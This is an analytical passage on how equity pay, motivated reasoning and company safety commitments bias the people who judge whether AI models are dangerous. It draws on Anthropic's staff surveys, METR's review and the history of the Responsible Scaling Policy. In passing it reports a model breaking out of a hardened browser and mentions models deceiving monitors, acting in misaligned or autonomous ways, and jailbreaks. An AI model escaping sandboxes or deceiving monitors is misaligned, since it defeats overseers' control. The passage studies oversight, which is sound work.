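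Unvested equity makes an employee's threat to quit less believable, because executives know how much she would forfeit. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. His remark is weak evidence that money keeps people quiet. Staff may stay because they like the work, and some leave anyway, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did in September over safety concerns. Even vested equity hasn't always been secure, which was the issue in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

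Anthropic reportedly tries to hire people who can resist these pressures by asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Free Press Journal relays an anonymous and unverified account from one candidate who admitted that they wouldn't be happy. The question may start a useful conversation, but the answer is weak evidence of a candidate's motives, because someone who cares only about money would also say that she wouldn't mind.

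### Should companies pay evaluators in cash?

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl proposed paying cash instead of equity to the staff who judge whether a model is safe to build and release. He pointed out that nearly all AI company staff, including these evaluators, receive much of their pay in equity that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Evaluators therefore risk losing huge sums by reporting that a model is unsafe. Commenters on the post raised several objections.

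The first was cost. One commenter estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing that equity with cash for a thousand employees would cost about $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of employees work on evaluations. For 50 evaluators, the cost would be under $30 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford this, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

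Evaluators would be harder to persuade to accept cash pay instead of stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei received 1,717,000 stock units in June 2025, which the company valued at $9.26 million, or about $5.39 each. An award of $570,000 at that price would have been worth about $8.8 million when the company listed. An evaluator who had taken the $570,000 in cash would have ended up with over $8 million less than colleagues on other teams who took the stock. Few companies grow that much, and shares can fall, but an AI company may have to pay excellent evaluators a premium to work for cash alone.

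Evaluators paid in cash would also still own the shares they already had. One with $44 million in Anthropic stock would keep a large financial interest in the company even if her future pay included no shares. To remove that interest, the company would have to let her sell sooner than her colleagues and invest the money elsewhere, while preventing her from trading on what she learns from testing.

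Another objection was that companies would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and that people would find it harder to move in and out of the job. The definition doesn't seem very difficult. OpenAI's framework already calls for a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, so a company could cover everybody who chooses the tests, writes these reports or advises on them. But under a narrow definition, the executive who makes the decision would keep his shares, so he would get more honest advice and still have a financial reason to ignore it. One commenter preferred to remove equity from all technical and policy staff, so that more people could look at the problem without a stake in the answer. That would cost far more, and the commenter doubted that the companies could afford it.

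A commenter who had once made a similar proposal still favoured paying evaluators in cash rather than equity, but relayed the strongest objection they knew of. An evaluator who owns equity sends a costly signal when she raises an alarm, because everyone can see that she is acting against her own interests. One reply was that a company's response to a danger shouldn't depend on how much the warning cost the person who gave it. The commenter agreed, but didn't expect companies to meet that ideal.

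An evaluator who holds equity may leave more dangerous models unreported, but the warnings she does give may be more reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 90 of the dangerous models and mistakenly warns about 90 safe ones. An evaluator with equity warns only when the evidence is overwhelming, so she warns about 50 dangerous models and 18 safe ones.

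| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with equity |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 180 | 68 |
| Warnings that are correct | 50% | 74% |
| Dangerous models she doesn't mention | 10 | 50 |

The shareholder's warnings are more convincing, but her silence is much less reassuring. Suppose a delay costs the company $100 million and releasing a dangerous model costs it $300 million. An executive should then delay a model whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in three. A warning from either evaluator puts the chance above that level, so the evaluator on cash pay stops 90 dangerous releases and the shareholder stops 50. The company's total costs, including unnecessary delays, are slightly lower with the evaluator on cash pay ($21 billion against $21.8 billion), and the difference is much larger if harm to outsiders is counted. The shareholder's more convincing warnings would be worth having if the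 executive refused to act on anything less than, say, a 60% chance of danger, but that refusal would be a bigger problem for the company than how it pays its evaluators.

One reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until someone proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude anyone without other income and leave the rest open to influence from whoever supported them in the meantime. It would also give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

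### Reasons to overstate a danger

Paying safety staff in cash instead of equity would remove one reason for them to understate a danger, but not their reasons to overstate it. Those reasons get less attention because fewer people suspect safety staff of overstating danger.

A head of safety who convinces executives that the next model is dangerous will probably get more staff, more computing power for tests and invitations to more meetings. Redwood Research treats evidence of risk as a core way to persuade a company to sacrifice more for safety, provided that the person presenting it is right. But someone who mainly wants a larger department would present the same kind of evidence. Executives can't easily tell whether she is motivated by concern about the risk or by the wish for a larger department, and she may not be sure herself.

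Evaluators also risk more blame for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm. If an evaluator calls a model safe and it causes a disaster, investigators will look for who made that judgment, but if she warns about it and nothing happens, she can say that the precautions worked. Like a harsh penalty for concealment, this encourages her to report every doubtful result as serious.

Recruitment also affects how safety staff judge risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers to humanity. Such people were worried before they saw any test results. If two evaluators read the same ambiguous transcript, the one who already thought the model was dangerous will reasonably be more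 alarmed. She isn't necessarily wrong, since she may have thought about the problem for longer than anyone else at the company. But a safety team made up entirely of such people will have few members who argue the other side. This effect may be weaker than it was, since Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and Nolan's sources describe a struggle to preserve its safety-conscious culture.

Many safety staff also care what people outside the company think, because those people include friends and possible future employers. Some outsiders have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An employee who wants to keep the respect of people like Adler gains little by announcing that a model is safe.

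Critics also accuse AI companies of issuing warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, which is plausible for some warnings. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had broken out of a hardened browser, a customer could take that as evidence that the model programs well. But a warning that a model deceives its monitors would give customers no reason to buy it. If advertising were the main motive, companies would publicise dangerous abilities and say little about poor control.

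The first of the 88 risk factors in the prospectus Anthropic had to publish for investors is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That admission is poor advertising, but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it isn't good evidence of candour either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company used the prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic was less alarming when it addressed prospective investors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its warnings were advertising.

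### The cost of false alarms

An evaluator who exaggerates risk may lose her influence. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose a third evaluator also warns about 90 of the dangerous ones, but about 270 of the safe ones. Only a quarter of her 360 warnings are correct, which is below the one in three that would justify a delay. An executive who knows her record will ignore all of them, including the 90 correct ones. With 180 fewer false alarms, half of her warnings would be correct, and the executive would act on them and stop the 90 dangerous releases.

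In practice the executive doesn't know her record so precisely, and he is likely to judge it too harshly. The cost of a delay appears in the accounts within weeks, but a warning that prevented a disaster looks the same as a false alarm. Careful evaluators can therefore lose credibility too, which gives them a reason to save their warnings for the worst cases. They can partly remedy this by making predictions that colleagues can check soon, such as how many attempts an independent team will need to make the model break a particular safeguard. A good record on these predictions would make warnings that nobody can check somewhat more credible.

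Exaggerating risk can also lead a company to adopt the wrong safeguards. Redwood Research argues that a company under pressure from employees with poorly considered opinions will choose whatever calms them at the lowest cost. If an evaluator alarms her colleagues without explaining which safeguard would help, the company may create a new committee and leave its weak monitoring unchanged.

### A tester, a head of safety and a chief executive

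The combined effect of these pressures depends on a person's job. What follows is inferred from incentives, except for the figures on the founders' wealth and votes.

A junior tester who joined in 2026 probably has little vested equity, and she has the least to lose by leaving. Her report alone is unlikely to delay a model, and her manager's opinion matters more to her than the share price, so her bias will often follow his. She will be tempted to leave out doubtful results if he is under pressure to launch, but may be tempted to present them as discoveries if he runs a safety team that wants to be noticed.

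The head of safety has stronger reasons than her staff both to play down risk and to report it. If she holds $100 million in shares, a 5% fall costs her $5 million, and she has to work with the people whose launch she delays. But her budget depends on the executives taking danger seriously, and she will probably get much of the blame for a disaster. Wealth may also make it easier for her to report risk, since someone who has already sold $10 million in shares can afford to be fired, and losing $5 million of the remainder wouldn't change how she lives. She might well overstate risks in general when asking for staff and computing power, but understate the risk of a particular model the week before its release.

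The chief executive has the most money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds more than $20 billion in shares, so a 5% fall costs each of them at least $1 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges aren't binding and would still leave each founder with about $4 billion. But the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so investors can't simply remove them for delaying a model. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the share price would react to a costly safety decision and that investors would press the company about it. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary and would not bend to business pressure.

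A chief executive risks little by warning about AI in general, especially if he asks his rivals to slow down too, but he risks much more by warning about his own next model. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Amodei's public warnings are therefore a poor guide to how he would judge a borderline test result on the next version of Claude.

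## Biased judgement among honest evaluators

In all the models of advice and auditing described earlier, the evaluator first learns the truth and then decides what to report, so she knows when she is hiding a dangerous result. But borderline results need interpretation, and an honest evaluator with a stake in the answer may misread one without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People who want a conclusion to be true look for reasons to believe it, and usually find some. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

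Penalties for concealment don't help with this problem. In the reporting example, a 22.5% chance of an audit was enough to make a selfish evaluator report a danger. It would have no effect on an evaluator who sincerely believed there was no danger to report.

### How a preference becomes a belief

Honest evaluators can bias a result by checking unwelcome outcomes more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 chances to break out of a test environment, and it succeeds 50 times. Faulty software records one outcome in ten wrongly, so the log still shows 50 break-outs, but 5 of them never happened and 5 real ones are recorded as failures. The evaluator expected fewer break-outs, so she checks the 50 in the log and removes the 5 false ones. She doesn't check the failures, because they don't surprise her, so she misses the 5 real break-outs among them and reports a success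 rate of 45%. If the company's threshold for danger is 50%, she has wrongly cleared the model, even though every correction she made was right. A colleague convinced that the model was dangerous might check only the failures and report 55%.

Evaluators also choose which tests to run, and several choices may be defensible. They can allow the model one attempt or thirty, give it better tools, or count its average score instead of its best. Suppose a test has five defensible versions, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a real danger. An evaluator who picks one version beforehand will miss the danger 20% of the time. If she instead tries them one after another until she gets a reassuring result, she will miss it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice, versions of a test share many flaws, so the increase would be smaller. She may keep trying versions in good faith, thinking that the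 last one fixed a problem with the others.

A fixed rule takes away some of this freedom. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that, for many tests of dangerous abilities, the company counts the highest score that any version of the model achieved during training. This rule tends to overstate what the released model can do, but it does so regardless of what the evaluator hopes to find.

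### Valuing a company for a buyer or a seller

People can become biased simply by working for one side. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this in three experiments. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and one agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and the seller stated what they thought it was worth, and their agents advised them before they negotiated a price.

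Each agent also gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw. The experimenters asked the agents to be as impartial as possible and offered them an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of an expert valuation. The experts, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

The sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is more than half the experts' valuation, even though every agent could earn a bonus for accuracy. Because all of them were offered the bonus, the experiment can't show whether the gap would have been wider without it. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

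How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped their buyer or seller would reward them with more business. Even those on a flat fee favoured their own side. When Moore and his colleagues paid every agent a flat fee in another experiment, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

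Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity might therefore leave much of their bias in place, if they still feel they belong to the team that built the model. But each of these experiments had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions, and involved sums of a few dollars, so they are weak evidence about how an evaluator with $44 million in shares would think.

The remaining experiment asked 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms to judge five difficult accounting problems. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled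 "Auditor independence and bias".

### How anomalies become normal

An organisation can also drift into a mistaken belief over several years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. After an early flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a seal, which the design didn't allow for. They studied the damage and concluded that the margin of safety was still sufficient, and the flights continued. The damage recurred, and it seemed more normal after each safe return, until the engineers regarded it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved followed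 NASA's procedures and nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but they judged each anomaly against earlier anomalies instead of the original design.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching because of the cold weather. Their argument looked weak, partly because the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage, and found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

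AI companies could drift in the same way if they compare each model mainly with the one before it. Anthropic noted this danger when it tested Opus 4.6 on questions about unusual biological engineering. The model scored 60%, up from 52% for its predecessor, while biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on some of the questions. Anthropic called the increase substantial and declined to use the test as strong evidence that the model was below its next threshold, because comparisons with earlier models can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide that a model has crossed an important threshold.

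Anthropic's conclusions have become less certain from model to model. In February 2026, it judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate its research, but called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". In June, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Both conclusions may have been correct, and a complacent company probably wouldn't have published these remarks. But if Anthropic can accept slightly more doubt each time, outsiders can't tell how much doubt would make it stop.

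There is also some evidence against drift. In September, Anthropic attributed one of its assessments of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic became less confident after these anomalies, unlike the shuttle engineers, who became more comfortable as anomalies accumulated.

### When denial spreads through a company

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to stop questioning what its members believe. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled how it could arise among people who each weigh costs and benefits. In his model, people feel hope or dread when they think about the future. Ignoring bad news spares them some dread now, but leads them to make worse decisions later.

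Suppose an engineer sees signs of a serious flaw in her company's next model. Ignoring them would spare her the dread of future losses, but she would waste effort on a product that is likely to fail. With invented numbers, say she would lose 5 units from that wasted effort. If her colleagues face the problem, they will limit the damage and she will have only 2 units of dread to avoid, so she faces it too. If they ignore it, the damage will grow, and she will have 10 units of dread to avoid. She can't prevent the damage alone, and ignoring the signs now spares her more than she loses, so she joins in the denial. The same group of people could therefore settle into either realism or denial.

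In Bénabou's model, denial spreads when other people's denial makes the truth worse for you, and tends to limit itself when their denial helps you. For example, your colleagues' excessive optimism might keep a worthwhile project going through a difficult year, which would make the bad news easier to face. Denial also tends to spread from the top down, because a chief executive's mistakes affect his employees more than any one employee's mistakes affect him.

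An AI company seems to meet the condition for contagious denial, since one reckless release could destroy the value of everybody's shares. A conscientious employee isn't necessarily less prone to denial than a selfish one, because she also dreads what might happen to strangers. But the model only describes what could happen, and it gives equal reason to think that a chief executive who openly discusses bad results can spread realism.

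### Which risks developers act on

Direct evidence about AI developers is scarce. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as customer support with little supervision. The developers ranked five risks to their own products and explained their rankings. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would make the agent perform badly, 13 to those that would put off users, and 12 to serious failures once the product was in use. Eleven mentioned breaking regulations, and nine mentioned clients' worries or other business priorities. The developers paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as job losses.

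When asked what held back work on safety, 22 respondents mentioned engineering effort, 12 said safeguards made the agent less useful, and nine mentioned lack of time. Fifteen described some risks as belonging to another team or outside their job, including one who called regulatory issues "not really my concern".

The developers could have done all this without deceiving themselves about a risk. If every meeting is about whether the product works and whether clients will buy it, a danger to third parties may never come up. One finding also counts against motivated reasoning. Developers tended to give a risk more priority when nobody fully understood how to fix it, and people looking for excuses would probably have done the opposite.

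The study probably describes product teams at OpenAI or Anthropic better than it describes their evaluators, whose job is to look for dangers that may never affect sales. The developers in the study were mostly concerned with errors, leaks and misuse of tools, and nobody asked them to judge a possible catastrophe. They all worked at IBM, and the interviews recorded what they said about their decisions, which may differ from what they did. Lee and colleagues chose people who had already worked on reducing risks, so other developers may think even less about harms to outsiders.

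### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic's staff surveys provide some of the best evidence about judgement inside a frontier laboratory. The company has used them to help evaluate new models since at least Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. By the time it tested Opus 4.6, a survey had become its main evidence on whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. That ability was one of the capability thresholds in its safety framework, and crossing it would have brought extra obligations.

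Anthropic relied on the survey because most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. For the survey, the company asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model, with better supporting software, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

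Five of the 16 initially gave answers that pointed towards danger. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. It reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore gives a slightly different result:

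| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The five may well have misunderstood the question. However, Anthropic didn't ask the other 11 to reconsider, so the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR thought staff might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It found no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

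METR's more serious objection was to the available answers. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16. The wording may also have influenced respondents. Staff read at the start of the survey that it would help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question came under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

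Choosing the right respondents was harder. Anthropic's previous surveys had concentrated on heavy users of its models, and this time it deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure. Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but people who use a model less may not know what it can do. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by a median of 100%, which was lower than heavy users' past estimates. Anthropic could have defended either sample, but the new one made the model look less capable.

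METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation. Anthropic had neither kind of evidence when it released the model. (It could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it didn't.)

The next survey, in which Anthropic asked 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, was less reassuring. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, according to the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. *Section 2*, an online summary of the same evaluations, reports that four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on supporting software.

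### Making judgement less biased

Companies can choose their tests in advance, which prevents evaluators from choosing a test after seeing the results. Anthropic did this in a trial with 20 molecular biologists, some using Claude and others only the internet. It registered beforehand that it would be concerned if Claude's users did significantly better and at least some of them fully succeeded. Claude's users scored about twice as high, but the expert graders didn't broadly agree that any of the plans was likely to succeed.

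A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. In another trial, experts used Claude to write instructions for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders counted the critical mistakes. Anthropic had originally registered an average of fewer than 4.5 mistakes out of 18 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, so the change didn't affect the conclusion. But if people using a later model average 3 mistakes, that result won't count as a warning sign, although it would have under the old threshold.

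Another remedy is to have one team argue that a model is safe and another that it is dangerous. In the valuation experiments, the two sides' private valuations averaged $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, close to the experts' $14 million. Each side was badly wrong, but their errors almost cancelled out. An executive could benefit in the same way if the two teams had biases of similar size, which is doubtful when both own shares in the company. Anthropic has a team that independently criticises the evaluators' report before the chief executive decides, but its members work for the same company as the evaluators.

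Evaluators could also record forecasts as percentages and check them later. In the experiment where every agent received a flat fee, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right. People who never see how their forecasts turned out have little reason to become less confident. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 asked about the next three months, so the company could have compared the answers with what the model could do by May. But it would have learned little from an answer of "unlikely", which could mean 2% or 49%.

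Anthropic has responded to demands for firmer tests by saying that it may have to rely more on expert judgement as models outgrow the tests. It has a good argument for setting aside the tests that Opus 4.6 passed, because they were designed to rule danger out. A model that fails at short research tasks can't replace a researcher, but one that succeeds may still be unable to organise a week's work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model, but thought that the company's system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's system was worse.

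METR recommended that Anthropic supplement its surveys with other evidence, such as measurements of how quickly the company's algorithms were becoming more efficient, and make the surveys larger and more neutral. It also suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%. With little extra effort, Anthropic could also have decided beforehand how many worrying answers would count as crossing the threshold, and questioned all 16 people again instead of five.

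## When a safety rule makes it costly to admit danger

If Anthropic had concluded from its staff survey that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, its own safety framework would have required it to write a formal case explaining how it had dealt with the resulting risks. Other conclusions would have required it to do far more. A company can therefore have a reason not to find a danger, even if its evaluators are honest and own no shares, because the finding would place a burdensome duty on the company.

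Suppose a company must decide whether to declare that its new model has crossed a capability threshold. If it declares a crossing, its own rules require it to add safeguards, which cost 1 unit and prevent any harm from the model. If the model has crossed the threshold and the company doesn't declare it, the model does 10 units of harm. The company bears 2 of those units through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

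For society as a whole, a declaration is worth its cost if 10p > 1, so p > 10%.

For the company, it is worth its cost only if 2p > 1, so p > 50%.

When the company puts the probability that its model has crossed the threshold between 10% and 50%, it does not declare a crossing, although society would gain if it did. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because an executive who puts the probability at 40% can truthfully say that the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

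A stricter rule can make this worse. If the safeguards cost 2 units, the company merely breaks even when it is certain of a crossing, so it never has a reason to declare one:

| Cost of the safeguards | Society gains from a declaration above | The company gains from a declaration above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | Never |

An expensive duty can also discourage testing. Suppose the safeguards cost 3 units, the company thinks there is a 30% chance of a crossing, and a free test would settle the question. If the company skips the test and says nothing, it expects to lose 0.6 units (0.3 × 2). If it runs the test and keeps its promise to declare a crossing, it expects to lose 0.9 units (0.3 × 3). The company is therefore better off not testing, even though the test is free.

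A weaker rule may therefore prevent more harm than a strict one. If safeguards cost the company only 0.2 units but prevent only half the harm, declaring a crossing saves the company 1 unit when the model has crossed the threshold, so it will declare whenever the chance of a crossing is above 20%. At a 60% chance, these safeguards prevent 3 of the 6 units of expected harm, while the strict rule, which costs 2 units, prevents none because the company never invokes it. But weakening the rule helps only up to a point. If admitting danger had no consequences, a company would readily admit every danger, but its admissions would prevent no harm unless someone outside the company acted on them.

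### From if-then commitments to discretion

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It later described the policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model could do something dangerous, such as helping to create a biological weapon. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would require. The company hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster, that rivals would copy it, and that a model crossing a threshold would give governments evidence that they needed to act.

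Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready had an exception from the beginning. GovAI points out that the 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it.

Anthropic's precise testing rules required it to test its models every three months, devote computing power equal to 1% of a model's training to bringing out its abilities, and leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one area couldn't establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and concluded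 that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

Anthropic gave itself more flexibility in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. It doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed numbers for computing power and safety margin. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, arguing that they could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. Instead, its staff had to make the case that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

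This was stricter in one respect. In the example, a company required to declare a crossing unless it could show that the probability was below 10% would declare one exactly when society would want it to. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model posed little risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, although it hadn't shown that the risk was high. But Anthropic's own staff and executives also decided whether an argument was convincing enough, so the outcome depended heavily on how much doubt they would tolerate.

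Version 2.0 also widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. As GovAI observes, this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Readers could easily miss this, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

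Version 2.2 made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet, and it took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. The only insiders the company had been excused from stopping were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but now it was excused from stopping any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions. That may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have accepted the same argument a year earlier.

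As it became harder to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research, Anthropic promised to publish a sabotage risk assessment for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold for that capability. Publishing the assessment without declaring the threshold crossed was a sensible response to uncertainty, and a report took little enough work for Anthropic to do it. Higher thresholds would have required much more than a report.

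### Where the commitments worked and where they backfired

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. He thinks the old policy worked well in one area, had mixed results in another, and created bad incentives at its higher levels.

It worked best on jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy. The company's researchers gave priority to classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, because the policy created pressure to do so. But inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the company's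 products and keep them running cheaply, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and somebody had to decide which customers deserved an exemption. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a common reason to cooperate. (Karnofsky isn't sure that the result justified all the effort.)

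The policy led Anthropic to expand its information security defences faster, especially those protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Much of the work went into limiting how quickly data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available, while others had a much easier standard in mind.

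The trouble came with ASL-4 and ASL-5, which Anthropic had never fully defined but which people generally understood to require protection against thieves working for a state. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which has concluded that security against the most capable states isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

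Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring one of these thresholds crossed could do enormous damage to the company. Karnofsky describes strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on course to be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. His evidence is valuable because he saw the process from inside, but he was arguing for a change he had wanted for about a year, and someone affected by motivated reasoning would also say their judgements had been reasonable.

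The distant goals didn't make people work harder. Karnofsky found that the urgency of the ASL-3 preparations had disappeared, because staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope that the thresholds were far away. He concluded that a commitment motivates people best when it is demanding but achievable. In the example, a company will work to reduce the cost of a duty from 1 to 0.5, but if it can't see how to get the cost below 10, it is more likely to argue about whether the duty applies.

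Anthropic describes the evidence on biological weapons as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies haven't settled the question, partly because more powerful models have appeared by the time the studies finish. The ambiguity matters most when a company and society disagree about how much evidence should trigger action. Under the rule in the example, a company stuck at 30% doesn't have to act, even though everyone else would be better off if it did.

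### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a well-funded state couldn't steal their models or use them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, but it does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

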